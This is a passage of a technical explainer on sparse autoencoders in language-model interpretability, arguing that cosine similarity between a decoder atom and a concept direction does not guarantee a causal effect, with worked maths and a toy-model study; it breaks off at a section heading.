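# Geometric match versus causal effect: why cosine similarity between a sparse autoencoder's decoder atom and a concept label can mislead

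## Decoder directions, concept labels and cosine similarity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned parts, drawn from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. They name the parts in a separate step, often by comparing directions. Each part has a direction, and if it points nearly the same way as a direction that stands for a labelled concept, the part gets the concept's name. This match shows only that the two directions are similar. Whether it also shows how the larger network behaves depends on how an SAE is built.

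### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every layer represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from the token's running vector and adds it to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small and open, the vector has 768 entries, so it is a point in 768-dimensional space.

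SAEs rest on the assumption that networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out this assumption at length. When several properties are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the property is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have their own direction.

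A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network gives features directions that are almost perpendicular, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. These directions overlap slightly, so one active feature looks like a faint trace of many others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

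### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, which they trained on residual-stream vectors from GPT-2-small and GPT-4. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ SAE features, the encoder computes one number per feature:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_j \cdot (x - b_0) + b_j\big)$$

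Here $w_j$ is the encoder weight vector of feature $j$, $b_0$ and $b_j$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z_j$ is the feature's activation, and the feature fires when $z_j$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

$$\hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, u_j$$

The vector $u_j$ is the decoder atom, the direction that feature $j$ adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on total activation. The penalty pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero.

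The penalty also shrinks every activation, including the correct ones. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced it with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the others to zero. A feature's activation then depends on the other features' encoder outputs as well as on its own weights. Two other common rules are JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs.

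In the two equations, the encoder and its activation rule determine when a feature fires and how strongly, while the decoder atom determines only what the feature adds once it has fired. The vectors $w_j$ and $u_j$ need not be the same. Gao and colleagues started training with the two equal, but training can then make them differ. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often they diverge. It paired features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, with features of another SAE, once by decoder atom and once by encoder vector. Most pairs with similar atoms also had similar encoder vectors, but for a smaller group the two methods gave different matches.

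### Concept directions

To label an atom by its geometry, a researcher needs a concept direction to compare it with. In a toy model this direction is known exactly, because the experimenter built the data. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time, and tested which directions an SAE would find. Because these directions are the ground-truth features, a bad match can't be due to an error in the label.

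Real networks come with no such list. The simplest substitute is a difference of means, which is the average activation on inputs where the concept is present minus the average on inputs where it is absent.

$$c = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{concept absent}]$$

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, computed a direction for each of 83 concepts in GPT-2-small, using eight positive and eight negative prompts per concept, and called this direction the weakest link in the procedure. Its quality depends on the prompts. If the positive prompts share a sentence pattern that the negative ones lack, the direction includes the pattern as well as the concept. When Bal generated country prompts from a single template, the directions for different countries were correlated.

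A probe is a small classifier that predicts from an activation $x$ whether the concept is present, usually by passing $w \cdot x + b$ through a logistic function. Its weight vector $w$, the direction that best separates the labelled examples, can serve as the concept direction. It may differ from the difference of means, because a probe can put weight on one entry of $x$ only to cancel noise in another.

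For images, the concept label can also be a text embedding. Models such as CLIP map pictures and captions into one shared space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the phrase "a photo of a dog". A researcher who trains an SAE on the image vectors can compare its atoms directly with the vector for a word, without labelled pictures.

### Cosine similarity, matches and recovery bars

The comparison itself is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

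$$\cos(c, u_j) = \frac{c \cdot u_j}{\|c\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Many studies take the absolute value of this signed cosine, called the unsigned cosine, reasoning, as Bal puts it, that a feature and its exact negation are equally good correlational matches. An atom pointing directly away from the concept then also scores 1. Since activations are never negative, the SAE can add an atom but cannot subtract it, so the discarded sign matters for the feature's effects.

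The match for a concept is the atom with the highest cosine in the dictionary. The unsigned version of this score is $\max_j |\cos(c, u_j)|$, while Korznikov and colleagues use the signed maximum. The average of the maximum over a full set of ground-truth features is the mean max cosine similarity, a common summary score for a dictionary. Studies also differ on whether two concepts may share an atom. Bal allows it, so that collisions show up in the results. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, counts a dictionary as recovered only if every ground-truth feature has a separate atom.

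A concept counts as recovered when an atom's cosine similarity to it passes a threshold, and these thresholds vary considerably. Bal uses 0.90 in a toy model and 0.5 in GPT-2-small, where the concept directions are only estimates. Plascencia reports results at 0.95 and 0.90, and Korznikov and colleagues count matches above 0.8. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the atoms of one SAE with those of a larger one, without concept labels. It set thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploratory analysis. A threshold of 0.90 allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees between the two directions, 0.7 allows about 46 degrees, and 0.5 allows 60. The squared cosine is the share of the atom's squared length that lies along the concept direction, so at a cosine of 0.5, three quarters of the squared length is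 orthogonal to the concept.

In Plascencia's results, the number of features counted as recovered depends heavily on the cosine threshold. The data had 256 ground-truth features in 64 dimensions. At the best penalty setting for dictionaries of 256 atoms, reconstruction was close to perfect and the median best cosine was 0.73. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore count more than half of the features as recovered. The count falls to about 23 at a threshold of 0.90 and to about one at 0.95.

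### The chance level

With thousands of atoms to choose from, some atom will point partly towards any given direction, so the best match's cosine similarity needs a baseline, starting with the cosine of a single random pair. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) rigorously proved the folklore result that almost all random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of a random pair averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates for a different purpose.

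For the best of $m$ atoms, Korznikov and colleagues supply the needed step. The probability that one random atom reaches a signed cosine of $\tau$ is at most $e^{-d\tau^2/2}$, so the probability that any of $m$ atoms does is at most $m\,e^{-d\tau^2/2}$. Unsigned cosine gives each atom two ways to succeed, which doubles the bound. Setting $2m\,e^{-d\tau^2/2}$ equal to 1 gives the cosine at which a chance match stops being likely:

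$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m)}{d}}$$

An SAE for GPT-2-small with 32 atoms per dimension, a standard ratio, has $m$ = 24,576 and $d$ = 768. Then $\ln(49{,}152)$ is about 10.8, and $\tau$ is $\sqrt{21.6/768}$, or about 0.17. This bound is slightly high, and the typical best match under the exact distribution is nearer 0.15. By the same bound, the probability of random directions reaching a cosine of 0.5 in this space is below $10^{-36}$.

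High cosines are much more likely to arise by chance in low-dimensional spaces. Bal's toy SAEs have 128 atoms in eight dimensions, where the approximation fails and gives 1.18, above the maximum possible cosine of 1. Under the exact distribution, the best unsigned cosine among purely random atoms is typically a little over 0.8 and has about a one-in-nine chance of passing the 0.90 threshold. A match at 0.90 in the toy model is therefore weaker evidence against luck than a match at 0.5 in GPT-2-small, even though the alignment is much closer.

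Real atoms are not random, so the 0.17 is best read as a floor. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that pairs of trained atoms have high cosines slightly more often than random pairs do. Related atoms can overlap considerably more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the atoms of features that detect words beginning with "a", "ab", "ac" and so on in two Gemini SAEs. The median cosine between these atoms was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 atoms and 0.008 in one of 131,072, so the overlap depends on the dictionary as well as the concepts.

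Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured cross-talk, which is how much a linear readout of one direction picks up from all the others. Each of the 40 released decoder matrices they tested, including 24 from SAEs, had more cross-talk than a random matrix of the same shape. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had almost none of this excess, which suggests that it comes from what the trained model learned. Cross-talk is an average over the dictionary, so we can't tell from this result how much higher the best chance match gets.

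Concept directions are not random either. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both atoms and differences of means tend to lie along those directions. If the two effectively shared only 100 of the 768 dimensions (an illustrative figure), the formula would give a chance match of 0.46, just below the 0.5 threshold. Bal's results in GPT-2-small give reason to suspect this kind of problem, because a single atom was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

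### Ablation, steering and what a match stands in for

To find out what a feature does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes its contribution from the activation vector, and steering adds a chosen amount of its atom:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_j(x)\,u_j \qquad\qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\,u_j$$

In both cases, the rest of the network runs on the changed vector, and the researcher compares the output with the original output. Ablation depends on the encoder through $z_j(x)$, while steering uses only the atom, at a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher picks. When a match has a negative sign, $\alpha$ must also be negative. Bal's first steering code did not account for the sign, and it recorded an effect of exactly zero on a test model with a negative match.

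A cosine match requires no runs of the model, whereas interventions require many for every feature. Once the concept direction exists, finding its best match in a dictionary of 24,576 atoms takes one matrix multiplication, about 19 million products, on weights that anyone can download. A direction from a toy model or a text embedding does not require activations from the network under study. Leask and colleagues used decoder cosine because testing every combination of features from two SAEs was computationally infeasible, and Borobia and colleagues could analyse each of their 40 decoders in seconds. Bal ranks the match as the least demanding of the available checks on a feature.

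A label based on a cosine match usually implies more than the cosine measures. Suppose an atom has a cosine of 0.9 with a direction for French text, and a researcher calls its feature "the French feature". This can mean that the atom points in the French direction, that the feature responds to French, as measured by its firing fraction (the share of French inputs on which it is active), or that the feature affects the model's behaviour, so that removing it makes the model worse at French and adding it makes the model write French. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, make the same distinctions when they compare features across SAEs, using separate similarities for decoder atoms, activation patterns and effects on the output. The cosine between $c$ and $u_j$ directly measures only where the atom points, since its formula includes neither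 the encoder nor the rest of the network.

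## Why a well-aligned direction may have no effect

### The first-order effect of a feature

Ablating feature $j$ shifts the activation vector by $-z_j(x)\,u_j$, and the later layers of the network turn this shift into a change in the output. Let $F$ stand for everything those layers compute, from the activation vector $x$ to the logits, which are the scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. If the shift is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change:

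$$F\big(x - z_j(x)\,u_j\big) - F(x) \;\approx\; -\,z_j(x)\,J(x)\,u_j$$

The matrix $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of $F$. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one entry of the activation vector, so the matrix measures how sensitive the output is to the activation vector on that particular input.

Researchers often care about a single number, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "London". The Jacobian is then one vector, the gradient $g(x)$, and ablation changes the number by about $-z_j(x)\,(g(x)\cdot u_j)$. With an activation of 3 and $g(x) \cdot u_j = 0.2$, the number falls by about 0.6. If the activation is 0, or if the atom is perpendicular to the gradient, the estimated change is 0. For steering, the chosen strength $\alpha$ replaces $-z_j(x)$.

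The cosine with a concept direction depends on neither $z_j$ nor $J$, so a close match can fail in two ways. A matched feature is read-inert if it does not fire when the concept is present, for instance because a more specific feature fires in its place (absorption). Ablating it then has no effect, although adding its atom may still have one. A matched feature is write-inert if adding its atom does not change the concept's output, even if the feature fires reliably.

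For any single behaviour, the directions perpendicular to the gradient span all but one dimension of the space, or 767 of 768 in GPT-2-small. Fewer directions leave the whole output unchanged. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B affect the logits, though their 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well above the possible maximum. An atom may therefore change the output without changing the labelled behaviour.

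Sarkar and Deka also counted the features whose average first-order effect on the output passed a fixed threshold, in dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. Across that range, this count grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427, while the number of features with a firing frequency above one in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. They chose the threshold so that 2% of the smallest dictionary would pass, so the growth is more informative than the figure of 328. A larger dictionary gives every label more atoms to match, but nearly all the added features that fire have effects below the threshold.

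The formula is a first-order approximation, so it can be inaccurate when ablation shifts the vector a lot. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error by half the squared activation times the largest curvature of $F$ anywhere on the path from the original vector to the ablated one. To show why the whole path matters, they use the function $F(t) = t + Kt^3$, starting at $t = 0$ and moving by −1. The formula predicts a change of −1, but the true change is $-1-K$, which is zero for $K=-1$ and −11 for $K=10$.

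The approximation's accuracy depends on the intervention. Sarkar and Deka's score is the size of $z_j\,(g\cdot u_j)$, averaged over inputs, where the behaviour is a measure of change in the output distribution. Over 1,000 features, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, which replaces a feature's activation with its value from another run. When they set activations to zero instead, the correlation was only 0.36. An ablation may also change little because features are redundant. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining how a well-aligned direction can have no effect than for predicting how large a particular ablation's effect will be.

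### Same direction, different firing

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the directions of two atoms place no constraint on when their features fire, even in SAEs that reconstruct their input perfectly. They measure how far two features fire together by their co-activation:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

Co-activation is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

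In a small version of their construction, half of the inputs are weak and have the activation vector $(1,0)$, and the other half are strong and have $(3,0)$. Features A and B both have the atom $(1,0)$. A fires at strength 1 on the weak inputs only, and B fires at strength 3 on the strong inputs only. Together they reconstruct every input exactly. Their atoms have a cosine similarity of 1, but the features' co-activation is 0.

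An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this behaviour:

$$z_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - 0.5\,x_1) \qquad\qquad z_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\,x_1 - 1.5)$$

Feature A's encoder vector, $(-0.5, 0)$, points directly away from its atom. Suppose a researcher looks for the "strong input" feature by computing a difference of means, $(3,0)-(1,0) = (2,0)$. This vector has a cosine of 1 with both atoms, so cosine similarity cannot distinguish A from B. If the researcher picks A, ablating it on strong inputs changes nothing, because its firing fraction there is 0. Unsigned cosine adds another ambiguity, because two ground-truth features with opposite directions can match the same atom.

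The converse construction uses the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$. One feature has the atom $(1,0)$, the other has $(0,1)$, and both fire at strength 1 on the first vector and strength 3 on the second. The atoms have a cosine similarity of 0, but the features have a co-activation of 1. Comparing only the atoms would suggest that the features are unrelated, although they always fire together.

When Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained encoder in a real SAE with a random projection, the number of features that passed their effect threshold rose 9.27-fold. They conclude that the trained encoder mainly suppresses background features. On this interpretation, many atoms would affect the output if their features fired, but the encoder keeps those features at zero.

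### How the later layers change angles

Even if two features fire together, the network may respond to their atoms quite differently from what the angle between them suggests. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two features as the cosine between the output changes that their ablations cause, computed over the whole input distribution. To first order these changes are $-z_j\,J u_j$ and $-z_k\,J u_k$. If $J$ is the same on every input, the activations and the directions separate into two factors:

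$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot\frac{(Ju_j)\cdot(Ju_k)}{\|Ju_j\|\,\|Ju_k\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine between the atoms after $J$ has transformed them. It lies between −1 and 1, so causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation in magnitude. This is why features A and B above have a causal similarity of zero despite their identical atoms.

The same formula applies to a label if we replace $k$ with a ground-truth feature, $z_k$ with that feature's strength, and $u_k$ with the concept direction $c$. The formula does not contain the ordinary cosine between $c$ and $u_j$.

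Two examples with a single-number output show how much $J$ can change an angle. If the output is the sum of the two entries, $J$ is the row $(1, 1)$. The perpendicular atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ then each raise the output by 1, so their transformed cosine is 1. If the output is the second entry alone, $J$ is $(0, 1)$. The atoms $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, scaled to unit length, have a cosine of 0.98, but adding the first raises the output by about 0.1 and adding the second lowers it by the same amount, so their transformed cosine is −1. The component they share accounts for 99% of each atom's squared length but has no effect on the output.

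In a real network, $J$ varies with the input, so causal similarity is no longer a simple product. Suvorikova and colleagues show that it still cannot exceed the two atoms' co-activation when each input is weighted by how strongly the output responds to the atoms there.

### When a match does guarantee an effect

A close enough match can guarantee an effect if the behaviour also depends strongly enough on the concept direction. Let $c$, $u$ and $g$ be the concept direction, the matched atom and the gradient of the behaviour, and let $s$ be the cosine between $c$ and $u$. Angles between directions obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between $g$ and $u$ is at most the angle between $g$ and $c$ plus the angle between $c$ and $u$. *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021), a paper on clustering, writes this rule in terms of cosines:

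$$\cos(g,u) \;\ge\; \cos\big(\arccos\cos(g,c) + \arccos s\big)$$

The right-hand side is positive if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. In terms of cosines, the condition is

$$\cos(g,c) > \sqrt{1-s^2}$$

When this condition holds, adding the atom must push the behaviour in the same direction as adding $c$, to first order. Otherwise, some atoms with the same cosine $s$ have no effect or the opposite effect.

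| Cosine between atom and concept direction | Angle between them | Cosine that gradient and concept direction must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.87 |

An example in three dimensions lies exactly on the boundary:

$$c = (0.9,\ 0.436,\ 0) \qquad u = (1,\ 0,\ 0) \qquad g = (0,\ 1,\ 0)$$

The atom $u$ has a cosine of 0.9 with the concept direction $c$, which meets Bal's recovery threshold for toy models. Adding one unit of $c$ raises the behaviour by 0.436, and this effect comes entirely from $c$'s second entry. The atom's second entry is zero, so adding any amount of $u$ leaves the behaviour unchanged, as does ablating the feature, however strongly it fires.

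The sign can also reverse. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) uses the angle-addition formulas to rewrite the bound without inverse cosines, and the same step gives the full range of possible effects:

$$s\cos(g,c) \;\pm\; \sqrt{1-s^2}\,\sqrt{1-\cos^2(g,c)}$$

Suppose an atom has $s = 0.9$ and the gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept direction. Then $\cos(g,u)$ can lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69, so the atom may be more than twice as effective as the concept direction, or it may have the opposite effect.

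These are worst cases, and a random error in the atom's direction would do far less damage. If the part of the atom perpendicular to $c$ pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, it would typically change $\cos(g,u)$ by about 0.016 at $s = 0.9$, which is $0.436/\sqrt{768}$. The expected effect would then be two standard deviations above zero if the gradient had a cosine of 0.035 with the concept direction. In the eight dimensions of Bal's toy model, the same threshold is a cosine of about 0.35, so matches should fail more easily there.

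The reliability of a match thus depends on the rest of the atom. In a trained SAE, this remainder reflects whatever else the feature helps to reconstruct, rather than random noise, and later layers may respond strongly to it. We can only find out how often this happens by measuring trained models.

### A classifier's weights and the signal's pattern

The guarantee takes the concept direction as given, but that direction may be wrong for the purpose. Probe weights carry this risk even when the probe classifies perfectly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They distinguish a classifier's weights, which specify how to combine the measurements to extract a signal, from the signal's pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the measurements. They warn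 that a surgeon who used classifier weights to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Their simplest example has two measured variables, a signal $s$ and an unrelated disturbance $d$ such as a heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + d \qquad\qquad x_2 = d$$

The best classifier takes the difference $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly, so its weights are $(1,-1)$. The signal occurs only in $x_1$, so its pattern is $(1,0)$. The second weight has the same magnitude as the first only because it cancels the disturbance.

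An SAE atom that represented this signal perfectly would be $(1,0)$, but its cosine with the probe weights would be only 0.71. An atom that matched the weights exactly would be worse for steering, because adding $(1,-1)$ to the activations raises $s$ by 2 and also lowers $d$ by 1. This follows from $(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$, where $(1,1)$ is the disturbance's pattern.

The gap is larger in another of their examples, where two classes differ in the mean of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$, and the noise in the two variables is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$, so it puts twice as much weight on $x_2$, which carries no information about the class by itself. The pattern is again $(1,0)$, and its cosine with the weights is 0.45. At Bal's GPT-2-small threshold of 0.5, a researcher who used the probe weights as the label would reject the correct atom.

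Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts one into the other. For a single signal, the pattern $a$ is proportional to the covariance matrix of the data times the weights:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x\, w$$

The two point in the same direction if the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of activations. For a two-class label, the covariance between each variable and the label is proportional to the difference of means. The difference of means therefore estimates the pattern, if nothing else differs systematically between the two sets of prompts.

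In an SAE, the encoder vector $w_j$ corresponds to a classifier's weights and the atom $u_j$ to a pattern, so it makes sense to compare probe weights with encoder vectors and patterns with atoms.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why the cosine between a vector added to activations and a probe's weights is unstable. If every activation $x$ becomes $Ax$ for some invertible matrix $A$, the added vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while the probe weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. For example, if $v = w = (1,1)$, their cosine is 1. Stretching the first axis by a factor of ten changes the vectors to $(10, 1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. This change of units lowers their cosine to 0.20, although the probe's reading of $v$ is still 2.

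A trained network has one particular set of coordinates, and Yao and colleagues accept that its geometry is a fact about that network. An SAE's reconstruction loss also depends on Euclidean distance, so cosine is a natural way to compare atoms as parts of a reconstruction. But the loss measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, not what later layers do with them.

### The causal inner product

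If ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure, one based on a different inner product might be better. An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors and gives a number, and angles are defined from it. The usual choice is the dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes an alternative based on how a language model chooses words.

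At its final layer, a language model represents the context as a vector $\lambda(x)$ and each word $y$ as an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of the next word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves these probabilities unchanged but can change the angles between word vectors. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why the ordinary dot product between word vectors should be meaningful.

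Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular, and they call any inner product with this property a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes.

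To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are statistically independent. Knowing that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. They have no principle for setting these numbers, and set them all to 1 for simplicity:

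$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the word vectors vary a lot. For example, if the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the directions $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.6 but a causal inner product of $4/4 - 1 = 0$.

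The causal inner product also connects reading a concept with changing it. The average difference within word pairs such as "king" and "queen", $\gamma_W$, can serve as a probe on context vectors. Changing the concept means adding a different vector, $\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$.

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new measure, except within clusters of related concepts such as verb forms and language pairs. Adding the male-to-female vector raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the logit of "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word.

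The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than the interventions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that orthogonality results of this kind are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Yao and colleagues, summarising the dispute, add that whitening (rescaling by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$) can make directions nearly perpendicular. Neither point explains why the interventions made "queen" more likely relative to "king" while leaving capitalisation unchanged.

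SAE atoms are vectors that one adds to activations, so the relevant form of the inner product is the one for such vectors. Applying the conversion above to both vectors gives $\lambda^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda'$, without the inverse. At the final layer, the rows of $J$ are the unembedding vectors, so $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ equals $J^{\top}J$ apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of their mean. The cosine under this inner product is then essentially the transformed cosine of Suvorikova and colleagues.

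A follow-up paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), points out that the causal inner product controls differences between logits rather than probabilities. The paper replaces the fixed covariance with one that weights each word by its current probability, so the metric changes with the context. If a model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", this covariance contains no male-to-female direction, and a small push in that direction barely changes the probabilities. The same vector can have a clear effect in a context where "mother" is also plausible.

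Both papers by Park and colleagues concern the final layer, but most SAEs use activations from intermediate layers. The analogous metric at those layers is the average of $J^{\top}J$ over inputs. According to Sarkar and Deka, computing it exactly takes one backward pass per dimension for each input, or about 2,300 passes in Gemma-2-2B, which they call intractable at scale. A single behaviour requires much less computation, because one backward pass per input gives $g(x)$, and one matrix multiplication then gives $g(x)\cdot u_j$ for every atom in the dictionary.

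## A toy model with known features: the 77% and 9% figures

In July 2026, Bal used a toy model in which every true direction is known to count how often close matches fail under ablation and steering. The headline figures are 77% for a degraded SAE and 9% for a good one. The counts behind the 77% support a much weaker claim than the abstract's, and the 9% probably depends on ignoring the sign of the cosine.

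### The toy model and its SAEs

The design follows Elhage and colleagues. A small network receives 32 numbers, most of them zero on any given input, compresses them into a vector $h$ with eight entries, and tries to rebuild all 32 from it:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{32} x_i W_i \qquad\qquad \hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Each input $x_i$ is a ground-truth feature, and $W_i$ is its direction. On average, about 1.6 inputs are active at once. Eight dimensions cannot represent all 32 features without interference. Bal counts 22 features as well represented after training, and the main results cover those 22.

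Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the vectors $h$, four for every ground-truth feature. With about four SAE features active per input, TopK SAEs recovered all 22 features at the 0.90 bar with each of three random seeds. SAEs with a penalty on total activation recovered 77% of them on average (unrelated to the headline 77%). To measure how much the penalty shrinks activations, Bal kept each SAE's choice of active atoms and re-optimised only their strengths, which rose by 22.5% on average in the penalised SAE and changed by 0.05% in the TopK one.

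The causal test compares two TopK SAEs. The good one has $k = 4$ and a recovery precision of 1.00, meaning that each of the 22 features has an atom above the threshold. The degraded one has $k = 13$ and a precision of 0.11. "Degraded" refers to feature recovery, and such an SAE can still reconstruct its inputs well. With nine to 13 active atoms, Bal's TopK SAEs had roughly a tenth of the reconstruction loss of penalised SAEs at similar sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues found the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in their own synthetic data, where three of four SAE designs explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

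A likely reason for the low precision is that 13 active atoms is about eight times the number of active inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this mismatch in a toy model with 50 features in 100 dimensions, of which about 11 were active at a time. An SAE with 11 active atoms per input learned exactly the true features. With 18, it still learned many of them, but other atoms mixed several features. Even Bal's good SAE has more than twice as many active atoms as active inputs, and the degraded one has a far higher ratio than any SAE in that comparison.

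### Measuring the effect of a match

For each ground-truth feature, Bal took the atom with the highest unsigned cosine and intervened on it. In the ablation test, only that ground-truth feature is active. Bal encoded the resulting $h$, set the matched SAE feature's activation to zero, decoded, and ran the result through the toy model's own output layer. The score is the specificity:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average drop in output } i}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

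A specificity near 1 means the ablation disturbed the target no more than anything else. In the steering test, by contrast, the ground-truth feature is off, Bal sets the matched SAE feature to a fixed value, and the numerator is the rise in output $i$.

These ratios can become enormous because the denominator is often close to zero, since the output layer's ReLU often removes small disturbances to inactive outputs. In the first run, ablation specificities went as high as 2,609 in the good SAE and as low as −903 in the degraded one. The negative value means that removing the atom raised the output it should have lowered. Bal therefore reports medians.

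A match may have a specificity of zero because the feature fires with little effect, or because it never fires and there is nothing to remove. Bal distinguishes these cases by recording the firing fraction alongside every score, and calls a match causally inert only if that fraction is zero. In this report's terms, such a match is read-inert.

### The first run

In the good SAE, the median ablation specificity was 168.8, so removing a typical matched feature moved its target about 169 times as much as the average of the other outputs. In the degraded SAE, the median was exactly zero. For 17 of its 22 ground-truth features, the matched SAE feature never fired in 500 samples that contained only that ground-truth feature. The good SAE had two such matches, both with a cosine above 0.9999.

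Cosine similarity was still informative on average. With both SAEs pooled, its correlation with the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.657, so it accounted for a little under half of the variance.

### What the 77% is a percentage of

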